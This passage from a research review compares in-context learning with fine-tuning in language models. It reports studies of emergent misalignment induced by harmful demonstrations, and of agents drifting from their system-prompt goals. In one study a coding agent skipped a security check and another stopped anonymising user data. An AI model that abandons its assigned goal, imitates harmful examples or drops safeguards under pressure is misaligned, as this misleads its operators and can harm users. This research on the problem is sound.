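Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not in Realization*, accept that language models violate the martingale property and respond to the order of examples, but argue that these violations matter only to the extent that they worsen predictions. They prove that the expected extra loss when using a single order equals the extra loss when predictions are averaged over all orders, plus a nonnegative penalty for order sensitivity.

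After 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5 7B's loss was 0.020 bits per toss higher than that of an exact Bayesian predictor, and the 14B version's was 0.011 higher. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps probabilities from getting too close to zero. With few examples, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the context.

This is good evidence that the models approximate Bayesian prediction on simple data. It doesn't rule out drift, because a model can have a small loss despite a fairly large bias. Predicting heads with a probability of 58% for a fair coin adds only 0.019 bits per toss to the expected loss. Suppose a model has read 256 tosses, half of them heads, and always puts the probability of heads eight points above the share so far. If it then generates more tosses and reads each one, heads will make up about 68% of the sequence,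 on average, by toss 2,560. Low loss is a sensible standard for predicting outside data, but errors can accumulate when a model reads its own output.

Another reply is that the models are Bayesian but make different assumptions about the data. The martingale test on individual answers assumes exchangeability, and most text isn't exchangeable. If conversations in the training data usually become less formal as they go on, a perfect Bayesian predictor would write less and less formally. Its beliefs about what kind of conversation it was in would still be a martingale. Similarly, a model given a list of coin tosses might predict that the list will end and another kind of text will begin.

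This reply is reasonable if its assumptions are specified, but otherwise no result could refute it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. If each complete text counts as a hypothesis, with that probability as its prior, then the model's next-token predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly. This is true of every language model, even an untrained one. Like the exact weight patches, it is an identity, so it can't be used to predict behaviour.

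The claim is testable only if researchers fix the hypotheses and the prior before they see the model's answers. Feder and Urbanke did this for sequences whose labels followed a hidden structure. After 1,024 tokens, an exact Bayesian predictor built to assume such a structure had an extra loss of 0.038 bits per token, compared with a predictor that was given the source. Transformers with eight layers came close, at 0.040. Those with two layers had an extra loss of 0.134 to 0.143, nearer to the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that did not account for the structure.

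We could describe the two-layer networks as Bayesian under simpler assumptions, but different predictions can produce similar losses. The description would explain the networks only if it also predicted something about them other than their loss.

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model, but some tests don't depend on it. For example, *Martingale Score* (2025) checks whether a model's initial belief predicts which way that belief will change. If it does, the model may be becoming surer of what it already believed instead of responding to new evidence. The test still assumes that the evidence is roughly what the model should have expected, because a model that started out too cautious would show the same pattern when it correctly became more confident.

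The coin-toss results of Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. Distrust of summaries could explain why a summary of 64 tosses sometimes had the weight of only nine, but not why it sometimes had the weight of 151, or why writing out the counts, which adds no information about the coin, brought both forms of the evidence close to 64. The natural explanation is that the models approximate Bayes' rule with errors that depend on how the prompt presents the evidence. Predicting the effect of a long context would then require a theory of those errors as well as the Bayesian account.

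## The same examples in the context and in training

Researchers can test the equivalence claim directly by giving one model the same examples in context and as training data, without knowing what rule the model follows as it reads.

### Facts in reverse

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran this test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One of their datasets describes invented celebrities. A training sentence might name Daphne Barrington and then describe her as the director of a certain film. The test gives the description first and scores four names as possible continuations. The model was almost always right when it had the whole dataset in its context, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on it. Guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

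The dataset also included celebrities whose descriptions sometimes came before their names, and the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always chose names it had seen after a description. The likely reason is that training on a sentence makes its later words more probable after its earlier ones, but not the reverse. When the sentence is in the context, the model can attend to all of it, whichever half the question begins with.

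If reading a text had the same effect as training on it, the model should have failed in the same way both times. The difference is the clearest evidence so far that the two aren't equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues mostly used a single learning rate, so they didn't rule out every form of fine-tuning, but other researchers have found the same failure in several fine-tuned models.

The gap was smaller on other material. Context did moderately better than fine-tuning when the facts compared made-up things such as "glon" and "femp", and its advantage was larger when the model had to combine two statements into a conclusion. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context fell a lot. They also wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning on these documents did better than chance on reversed facts,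 perhaps because related sentences gave the model another way to reach the answer. Context still did better overall, even though the researchers included only an eighth of the documents because longer contexts confused the model. But when the documents gave only one fact about a category, context was barely better than fine-tuning at working out the rest. In a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat context on some of the tests.

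Lampinen and colleagues then had a model draw inferences from the training data in context, and added those inferences to the data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset matched or beat in-context learning on many of the tests. A model can therefore store a reversed fact in its weights, but it doesn't learn the reversal from ordinary fine-tuning on the original fact.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

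In-context learning and fine-tuning can also reach the same accuracy in different ways. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, labelled "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line separates the two labels when the pairs are plotted as points on a square. Both methods used the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label. The researchers then recorded the model's answer for all 10,000 possible pairs.

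Accuracy rose at a similar rate with both methods, but the mistakes differed. With examples in context, the model tended to give the same label to pairs that shared a number with an example. It also drew the dividing line too close to the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. The fine-tuned model showed some of the same preferences, but was less biased towards the diagonal. When the labels in the context strictly alternated, the model continued the alternation and ignored the numbers, even for pairs whose correct label was in the context.

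The methods also had different effects inside the model. After fine-tuning, the internal vectors in the middle layers fell into two opposite clusters, one for each label. When the examples were in the context instead, the vectors kept much more information about the individual numbers. A lighter form of fine-tuning made the clusters less pronounced, but the vectors were still much closer to those from full fine-tuning than to those from context. Since both methods used the same examples in the same order, this is good evidence that they generalise differently even when they score about the same.

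Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison with artificial languages. An invented grammar produced strings of symbols such as digits, so the language could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The researchers gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings, then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with one error. On this test, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

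With enough strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Results from in-context learning varied much more, with averages for up to 32 strings ranging from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. When models of around seven billion parameters received equal numbers of strings, fine-tuning usually did better, although three of them did almost as well in context. Unfamiliar tokens hurt in-context learning much more than fine-tuning.

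Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the altered languages. Fine-tuning and in-context learning did about equally well, and both did well only on the language with a single change. So fine-tuning's advantage on the original language didn't carry over to related ones. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar when they taught Gemini an invented mathematical procedure. In-context learning was better with few examples but improved little with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Models therefore seem to generalise further from context when a question requires an inference from stated facts, and from fine-tuning when there are many examples of an unfamiliar pattern.

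Ghosh and colleagues also compared how difficult individual strings were under each method. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the two methods are similar at first and diverge as the model learns the language better. That may be right, but part of the fall could be statistical. If a model has learned a language well, all valid strings may be about equally easy for it, and the small differences that remain correlate less between the methods.

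### Demonstrations and a small adapter

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains a small addition to it:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they contain 65,536. The addition to $W$ is the same for every query, whereas the exact weight patches of Dherin and colleagues vary with the query.

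Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared LoRA with demonstrations in 18 models of up to 27 billion parameters. They taught each model nine behaviours. Four were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate. Three were transformations of the input, such as repeating its last word. Two were arbitrary mappings, a letter cipher and a lookup table, which no model could know in advance. The gains below are on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show how much of each gain remained when the researchers replaced the demonstrations or the adapter with the average change it made, applied identically to every query:

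| Behaviour | Gain from demonstrations | Gain from LoRA | Demonstrations: gain kept by average change | LoRA: gain kept by average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.30 | 0.57 | 64% | 87% |
| Transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 | 46% | 89% |
| Arbitrary mappings | 0.02 | 0.87 | Gain too small to tell | 70% |

The comparison is unequal because LoRA trained on 160 answers and the context had four different demonstrations. The trait scores also understate what the demonstrations did. The pirate score measured overlap with particular reference answers, so a model could talk like a pirate in its own words and score low. In four of the ten models whose answers the researchers read, demonstrations produced pirate talk in 87% to 99% of answers, about as often as training did.

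The arbitrary mappings are the only behaviours that LoRA taught but demonstrations almost completely failed to teach. The prompt also contained the mapping's whole table of 26 words, so missing information can't explain the failure. This result also doesn't show that context can't teach an arbitrary mapping, because Mazzawi and colleagues' much smaller Gemma model looked up 32 invented dictionary entries perfectly from its prompt. The prompt's format may have caused the problem.

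The last two columns of the table show that LoRA mostly pushes every query in the same direction, while the effect of demonstrations depends more on the query. The two methods' average changes were also almost perpendicular to each other. Even so, the total changes the two methods made to the model's internal vectors became more alike in later layers. On four standard tasks, their cosine similarity rose from zero in the earliest layers to 0.74 in the last. This is much higher than Dai and colleagues' similarity scores, but we would expect some resemblance near the output, where both methods have to favour the same answers.

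Gröger and colleagues also trained an even simpler adapter, which adds one fixed vector at each layer. On 17 tasks it averaged 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. A fixed vector can't do much more than bring out abilities the model already has. Fine-tuning on familiar tasks may therefore mostly locate existing abilities, as Sewon Min said context does, though it does so in a different way.

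### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

Behaviour that the examples never show is the hardest to explain. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues later produced the same effect using only examples in context. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin's team explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to put the context first made the effect stronger.

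Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's answers still contained insecure code, but training on them didn't make the models broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depends on both what the answers contain and what they imply about the assistant.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar control for context by comparing demonstrations with documents. They put each of twenty sets of eight harmful answers, ten sets about money and ten about extreme sports, into two prompts. In one, the answers appeared as an assistant's replies to users, with a space for the next reply. In the other, they appeared as extracts from documents to consult, in the same order. The model then answered 64 questions, many on unrelated topics, and a second model judged whether each answer was coherent and misaligned.

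Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more misaligned answers with the demonstrations than with the documents for all 20 sets, by an average of 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. On the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, medicine and crime, it gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time with the finance demonstrations and 1.1% with the finance documents. People who graded a sample of answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one found a similar gap.

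Other versions of the prompt show that the question-and-answer layout isn't enough to produce a high rate of misalignment. When the financial advice appeared as a log of an assistant's earlier answers, with no request to continue, only 3.9% of the new answers were misaligned. Adding an instruction to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52.3%. The same instruction raised the rate for documents from zero to 68.0%, but had no effect when the documents contained sound advice.

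Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these results could simply reflect obedience, since a model that follows instructions will imitate bad behaviour when told to. The original demonstrations contained no such instruction, but the open space they left for a reply may have worked as an implicit one. They also put the harmful answers into the assistant's own turns of a conversation. Without an instruction to continue, at most 4.8% of new answers were misaligned. This result fits poorly with a simple Bayesian account, in which the assistant's own bad answers should be strong evidence of a bad character.

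With the instruction, the share of misaligned answers rose by about 45 percentage points in Gemini, whether the harmful text came from the assistant's turns or from a tool's output. The source of the text made a difference in Grok 4.1. For finance, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned when the text came from the assistant's turns, but fewer than 2% were when it came from a tool.

Both in context and in fine-tuning, therefore, the same harmful answers can have a broad effect or almost none, depending on how the surrounding text frames them. The persona selection model of Marks, Lindsey and Olah would explain both cases. An assistant that writes insecure code for a security class, or reads bad advice in a document, hasn't shown that it has bad intentions. But this similarity doesn't establish that the two processes are equivalent, because the experiments used different models and examples,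 and the fine-tuning used thousands of examples instead of the eight given in context. A direct test would be to fine-tune Gemini on Liu and colleagues' answers in both framings and ask it the same 64 questions.

### What makes a model rely on its context

How far context can change a model also depends on how much the model learned to use context in training. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) explains this by proposing that training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights when the context already provides it. Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 10%. In the simple case where the only weight is the word's log-odds, a training step changes that weight by 0.9 times the learning rate. If earlier pages have already raised the probability to 90%, the change is only 0.1 times the learning rate, so training on the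 same word stores much less in the weights.

The researchers pretrained models with 20 to 750 million parameters on ten billion tokens of long books, changing only how much text the models could read at once. Scores on tests of knowledge and language understanding improved as this length increased to about 2,048 tokens, then declined. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. This is only indirect evidence that the models trained on longer contexts stored less knowledge in their weights. The tests used short inputs, which may favour models trained on shorter contexts, and the models were very small by current standards.

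Uzunoglu and colleagues isolated the cause better with a fine-tuning experiment. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to answer exam questions, always with eight documents in the context, and varied how many were relevant to the subject. Models trained with more relevant documents later did better with helpful documents, but worse with misleading ones or none. Relevant documents also shifted training from the feed-forward layers towards attention. Models did better without documents when only their feed-forward layers were trainable. Those in which only attention was trainable made better use of helpful documents but were more easily misled.

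Similarly, when Lampinen and colleagues added rephrased facts to their training data, fine-tuning worked better if they split the documents into separate sentences. This may be because one version of a fact in the context made the next version too easy to predict.

In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to translate, with up to five worked examples in each training prompt. When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using their context, and later gained little even from a closely related example. When the examples were always the most similar ones available, the models learned less in their weights and copied more from irrelevant examples. Mixing similar and random examples preserved both kinds of learning. Developers can therefore shift a model's balance between context and weights by changing the examples it trains on.

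A model may be unable to use information it has extracted from its context. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), four open models were given long sequences of words arranged on a hidden grid or line, much like those in Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiment. The models' internal vectors came to reflect the arrangement, and the models could continue a sequence directly. They did much worse when the sequence was in the user's message and the answer had to come in a separate reply, although the vectors reflected the arrangement equally well.

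Lepori and colleagues then added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it. The models applied such rules correctly only about 40% of the time on a four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated each word's position, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself wasn't their main difficulty. Leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes succeeded but not reliably.

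This limits what we can conclude from Gemini's success with reversed facts. The context stated those facts, whereas the order of the words only implied the grid. Models may be able to use information in context flexibly when the text states it, but much less so when the text implies it. Lepori and colleagues didn't fine-tune models on the same sequences, so we don't know whether training would have made the grid easier to use.

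### After the context is gone

Examples in the context affect the model only while they are there, so in a new conversation without the celebrity dataset, Gemini can no longer identify any of the invented people. If a system saves the text and loads it into a later conversation, the effect can return. A fine-tuned model keeps what it learned in every conversation, including its mistaken bias toward certain names.

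Adding text to the context can also cancel the effect of other text there. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini harmful material and asked it to imitate the material, 40% to 56% of its answers were misaligned. After they added a system message describing the material as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four tests were misaligned. A system message might also suppress a fine-tuned behaviour, but removing the message would leave the changed weights in place.

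## A trading agent that departs from its assigned goal

A language model working as an agent calls software tools over many steps and reads its own earlier actions before choosing the next one. Those actions are part of the context, so they could work as demonstrations even though nobody chose them as examples. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether an agent's earlier actions can draw it away from the goal in its system prompt.

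### A fund with two possible goals

The agent manages a portfolio for an invented hedge fund. Its system prompt gives it the goal of either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, it receives a budget, reads news and growth forecasts, and uses tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. It can't serve both goals because high-emission stocks typically grow by around 9% a quarter, compared with 1% for low-emission stocks.

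In one version, the agent faces 30 quarters of pressure towards the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that a rival fund did better after dropping its environmental rules, or receive an email from a pension fund that needs higher returns. None of the messages instructs the agent to change its goal.

In another version, called goal switching, the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit until the fund's assets reach $5 billion, then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The agent has to check the assets itself to know when to switch. The researchers fixed the switch point in advance, after 2 to 64 quarters, and scored the agent on the next ten. They also ran this version with pressure towards profit during those ten quarters.

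The main drift score is

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\;\phi_b-\phi_e)$$

where $\phi_e$ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks that fit its goal, and $\phi_b$ is the same share in a baseline run with no pressure and no earlier phase. If the agent invested 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.2. After a goal switch, a second score measures drift through inaction, meaning how much more of the final portfolio is in high-emission stocks than in the baseline.

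Neither score can fall below zero, which exaggerates small amounts of drift. An agent that invests ten points more than the baseline in half its runs and ten points less in the other half hasn't drifted on average, but it scores 0.05.

### Results for four models from 2024

Under pressure alone, the wording of the system prompt strongly affected drift. When the prompt simply stated the profit goal, drift reached 0.5 to 0.6 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and more than 0.9 for the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With the emissions goal, drift was between 0.25 and 0.37. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the environmental messages were more persuasive or the models already preferred the emissions goal. Telling the agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

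Goal switching caused more drift, even with the more explicit prompt. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which never invested against its goal in 240 runs and only occasionally kept a few stocks it should have sold. Its longest first phase took about 86,000 tokens, and the scored quarters brought the context to more than 100,000. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly invested new money correctly but failed to sell its old stocks, a failure which worsened as the first phase grew longer.

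The researchers recorded only one first phase for each model and length, and all 20 scored runs continued from it. Anything unusual in that recording would have affected all of them, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent runs would.

### Distance or imitation

A longer first phase puts more text between the instructions and the agent's decision, but it also gives the agent more of its own profit-seeking to imitate. To separate the two effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long user message that repeated a single token. They kept the pressure on the agent during the scored quarters. Drift was much lower than after a real first phase, except on Haiku's inaction score, and rose only slightly with length. Distance in tokens therefore explains little of the drift. But the filler was one easily ignored message, so the test doesn't rule out an effect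 of many varied turns.

In the second test, the researchers kept the user's messages but replaced all the agent's actions and the tools' responses with a sentence of random characters. An agent that imitated this history would write more nonsense, make no trades and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and it rose most in the models that had drifted most in the original experiment. This is good evidence that models imitate their earlier turns. But random characters reflect no goal, so the test can't show whether the models had picked up the goal behind their past actions or only the actions.

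Arike and colleagues also compared each model's drift in these tests with its original drift at five lengths. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89 for the nonsense and from −0.48 to 0.77 for the filler. With only five points, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only one of the six correlations for the nonsense met that threshold. Even that one is weak evidence, because any two quantities that both rise with length will be correlated. The researchers call the result "only suggestive".

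The third test swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less at every length when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than when it continued its own. Sonnet invested against its goal for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Both models had pursued profit in these histories, so the difference may come from how they reasoned about their goal. But most of the individual differences were not significant, and Sonnet drifted much less than GPT-4o mini whichever history it continued.

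Another test strengthens the case for imitation. The researchers erased the history at the end of the first phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer rose significantly with the length of the first phase, so the cause must be the history rather than the more complicated portfolio. Filler of the same length had little effect, so imitation explains the drift better than length alone does. Forgetting the instructions also seems unlikely, at least in one run where Haiku correctly described both phases after 64 quarters, then wrote that it was now purely maximising performance.

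### Newer models and another model's history

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the Gemini and Claude models with and without written reasoning. The assigned goal was usually profit. Their drift score was based on current holdings, so an agent could bring its score back to zero by correcting its mistakes. For a fully invested portfolio, the score was the share held in the wrong stocks.

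The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini again drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning generally drifted further. Gemini and Claude with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to zero drift. All the takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini run, so we don't know how much drift the models would inherit from other histories.

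Goal switching gave similar results. This time the agent's goal in the first phase was to reduce emissions, and it then had to switch to making a profit. Most of the newer models switched with little drift when they had completed the first phase themselves. In the takeover version, GPT-4o mini completed the first phase and ten more quarters before a newer model replaced it. When the first phase lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. Most of the others invested new money for profit but kept the old low-emission stocks.

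A model that keeps old stocks may not have adopted the wrong goal. In a run without a takeover, Qwen3 correctly identified two stocks as poor performers but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. An unclear prompt can also raise the score. Menon and colleagues tested the takeover after pressure with and without a sentence saying that the budget included existing investments. GPT-5 mini's score consistently returned to zero only with the sentence, though the sentence made little difference for most other models.

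### Reversed goals, direct orders and a hospital queue

Menon and colleagues also tested whether a model would abandon its own past behaviour. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the original system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and Claude without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude with reasoning usually switched. In one run, its output included an exclamation that it had been doing the complete opposite of its mandate.

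Some models might resist drift because their training gives system prompts priority over users. To test this, the researchers put a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3 followed it next most often, even though it was among the models most prone to inherit drift. Gemini, and Claude without reasoning, mostly followed the user. A model's response to a direct order is therefore a poor predictor of whether a misleading history will change its behaviour.

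Menon and colleagues tested whether the results would hold for other tasks by having agents manage the queue in a hospital emergency department. The system prompt required them to put insured patients first, while reports of deaths and bad publicity pushed them to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the agent made. Only Qwen3 still drifted noticeably after taking over from a drifting GPT-4o mini. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning failed to recover fully after taking over. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which seems plausible. But they ran each experiment only five times, and two of the newer models did drift under ordinary pressure.

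We would also expect training to make an assistant prefer putting the sickest patients first, so drift in this case may be a return to that preference.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this with similar conflicts in both directions. They instructed GPT-5 mini to skip a security check to make a program faster, but added code comments in favour of security. By the ninth of 12 tasks, the model was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it hardly drifted. The model had resisted pressure in the trading simulation, but here it broke its instruction when the pressure matched a value it apparently already held. Training doesn't always protect such values, since code comments also led another model, Grok Code Fast 1, to stop anonymising user data.

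### Past actions as evidence

The Bayesian account doesn't straightforwardly predict drift after a goal switch, even if an agent's past actions are treated as demonstrations. An agent following the two-phase instructions and an agent whose only goal is profit both pursue profit in the first phase. If they would act in the same way, the likelihood ratio is one, and even 64 quarters of profit-seeking don't change the log-odds between the two explanations. A Bayesian model comparing these explanations would therefore switch goals when the first phase ended. GPT-4o mini may have been using a cruder explanation, such as "this agent buys high-emission stocks", or simply copying its past actions.

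The gradient account has a similar problem. If an agent's past actions match what it would have predicted, von Oswald and colleagues' gradient step has no error to correct, and Dai and colleagues' version doesn't predict which way behaviour will shift.

Both accounts work better when the history comes from another model. When GPT-4o mini abandons its assigned goal, its actions are evidence that the agent in the text doesn't follow its system prompt. Those actions also differ from what a stronger model would have predicted, so a gradient step has errors to correct.

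Suppose the system prompt gives log-odds of 6 in favour of the assigned goal, and each contrary quarter subtracts 0.3. After 30 contrary quarters the log-odds are −3, and the new model follows the goal with 5% probability. If each contrary quarter subtracted 0.1 instead, the log-odds would be +3 and the probability 95%. A small difference in how much past actions count could therefore determine whether a model inherits the drift or recovers.

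This also helps explain why newer models could resist pressure on their own but not after a takeover. A model that starts by following its goal fills its context with examples of doing so. Within a single run, these examples can reinforce each other, like early draws of one colour from Pólya's urn. After a takeover, the examples all favour the wrong goal.

### Old examples after the task changes

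Trading histories contain reasoning, news and tool results, which make the effect of the old actions hard to isolate. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) used prompts containing only examples. They trained small transformers on linear tasks, where the answer was a weighted sum of two input numbers, and quadratic tasks, where it was a weighted sum of their squares. At test time, they gave each model up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones, then asked it for another quadratic answer.

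The error grew with the number of linear examples that came first. Quadratic examples reduced it, but each additional one helped less. Reversing the order of the tasks gave the same result. If a model weighted every example equally, 20 examples of the old task and five of the new one would leave the old task with 80% of the influence.

As in Feder and Urbanke's experiment, no training sequence changed task partway through, so even a Bayesian predictor could be slow to adapt. The trading agent has an advantage here because its system prompt announces the switch, which the newer models usually recognised.

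The order of training tasks affected how well the small models recovered. Those that trained first on linear tasks and then only on quadratic ones adapted fastest to the quadratic examples. Models that saw both kinds in random order throughout training adapted least. But the first group did much worse when the test switched from quadratic to linear tasks, apparently because later training had made them forget some of what they had learned about linear ones. A model can therefore be less influenced by old examples because it has lost some ability to use them, rather than because it has become better at noticing a change. Rød and colleagues caution that their results for small models don't directly measure what happens in large language models.

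### Whether training can make past actions count for less

A few dozen quarters of GPT-4o mini's history weren't enough to override what GPT-5.1 would otherwise do. A longer history might be enough, so this result doesn't refute the claim that enough context overrides a model's usual behavior, but it's also possible that no amount would. Most models drifted more after a first phase of 32 quarters than after one of 16, but GPT-5.1 recovered fully from both, so these results give no way to estimate how much history it would take.

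Training could have produced this resilience in at least two ways. It could have given the system prompt more weight, or it could have made each past action weaker evidence. In the example above, raising the initial log-odds from 6 to 12 would have the same effect after 30 contrary quarters as reducing the evidence per quarter from 0.3 to 0.1. We could tell the two apart with longer histories, because the first model would reach even odds after 40 quarters and the second after 60.

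Training can't explain all the differences between the agents, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each have the same weights with and without written reasoning. When reasoning helped them, it presumably did so by adding text about the goal to the context, which counteracted the influence of the old actions.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, provide more direct evidence that training can reduce imitation. They noticed that a model writing a reply often attends to words at about the same position in its earlier replies, as if copying them. To discourage this, they generated two actions for the same situation, one with the full history in the context and one with only the recent part. They then trained the model to prefer the action generated with the shorter history, changing only 0.4% of its parameters.

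In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the copying pattern by more than 10% and raised the average score on eight agent tasks with the full history from 54.4 to 59.0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same score fell slightly, from 48.3 to 47.9. Training can therefore change how much past actions influence a model, but this method didn't work equally well for both models. Deleting most of the history whenever it reached 12 turns helped more, raising Qwen's score to 68.9 without this training. These tasks measured competence, so they don't show whether the same training would keep an agent pursuing its assigned goal.

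Studies of more recent models have also mostly measured competence. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had one model take over a programming task from another. They used two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model received either the full history or only the files as the first model had left them. The table shows how much of the gap between the weaker and the stronger model working alone each combination recovered:

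| Takeover | Full history | Files only |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

The stronger model did worse when given the weaker model's history, and the weaker model did better when given the stronger model's history. Arike and colleagues found the same pattern when they swapped histories, and it shows that much more capable models are still sensitive to another model's history. But a history also contains facts and mistaken conclusions about the task, so imitation may not be the only cause.

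Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, looked directly for imitation in tasks such as online shopping and travel planning. Models that took over a task tended to adopt the habits in the history they received. For example, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work less often after inheriting the history of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, and the smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's. Replacing the history with a summary reduced these effects. It also raised the larger model's average success rate after a takeover from 23.7% to 29.9%, but lowered the smaller model's from 28.6% to 14.7%. A summary seems to remove good examples along with bad ones, and probably some useful information.

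Another option is to keep the whole history but present it differently. In programming and other agent tasks, *AgentBaton* (2026) gave a new model the earlier actions either as turns in its own context or in a log file. The log file worked better when stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, took over. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that documents influenced Gemini much less than demonstrations did.

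## Long conversations and drift from the assistant's usual manner

The trading agents drifted after a long history of pursuing one goal, and that history was something like a set of demonstrations. Assistants also drift in ordinary conversations where nobody is trying to demonstrate anything. In-context learning could explain this if the conversation is evidence about what kind of text the model is producing. But a growing conversation also changes how the model divides its attention, which could cause drift regardless of the content.

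### Less attention for the system prompt

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) credits Kenneth Li and colleagues with an early measurement of drift. In 2024, Li's team had Meta's LLaMA-2-70B talk to a copy of itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li's team suspected attention decay was the cause. Softmax attention shares add up to one, so each new message leaves less for the system prompt.

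Suppose the system prompt has 500 tokens, each round of conversation adds another 500, and each token of the system prompt gets four times as much attention as a token of the conversation. After $r$ rounds, the system prompt's share of attention is

$$\frac{4\times 500}{4\times 500+500\,r}=\frac{4}{4+r}$$

The system prompt's share of attention is 50% after four rounds, 25% after 12 and 12.5% after 28. In the earlier example of a system prompt requiring French, training left the model with log-odds of −5 for French and the system prompt added 9. If the amount added shrinks in proportion to the share of attention, the log-odds are −0.5 after four rounds and −2.75 after 12. With more rounds, they approach −5, the value without a system prompt, but never go below it.

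Accumulating evidence has no such floor, and its direction depends on what the conversation contains. The two explanations therefore predict different results when an experimenter changes the history:

| Change to the history | Accumulating evidence | Fading attention |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless filler of the same length | Little or no drift | As much drift as before |
| Earlier replies that follow the instructions | Less drift | No difference |
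| Earlier replies that break the instructions | More drift | No difference |
| No system prompt at all | Drift still possible | Nothing to drift from |

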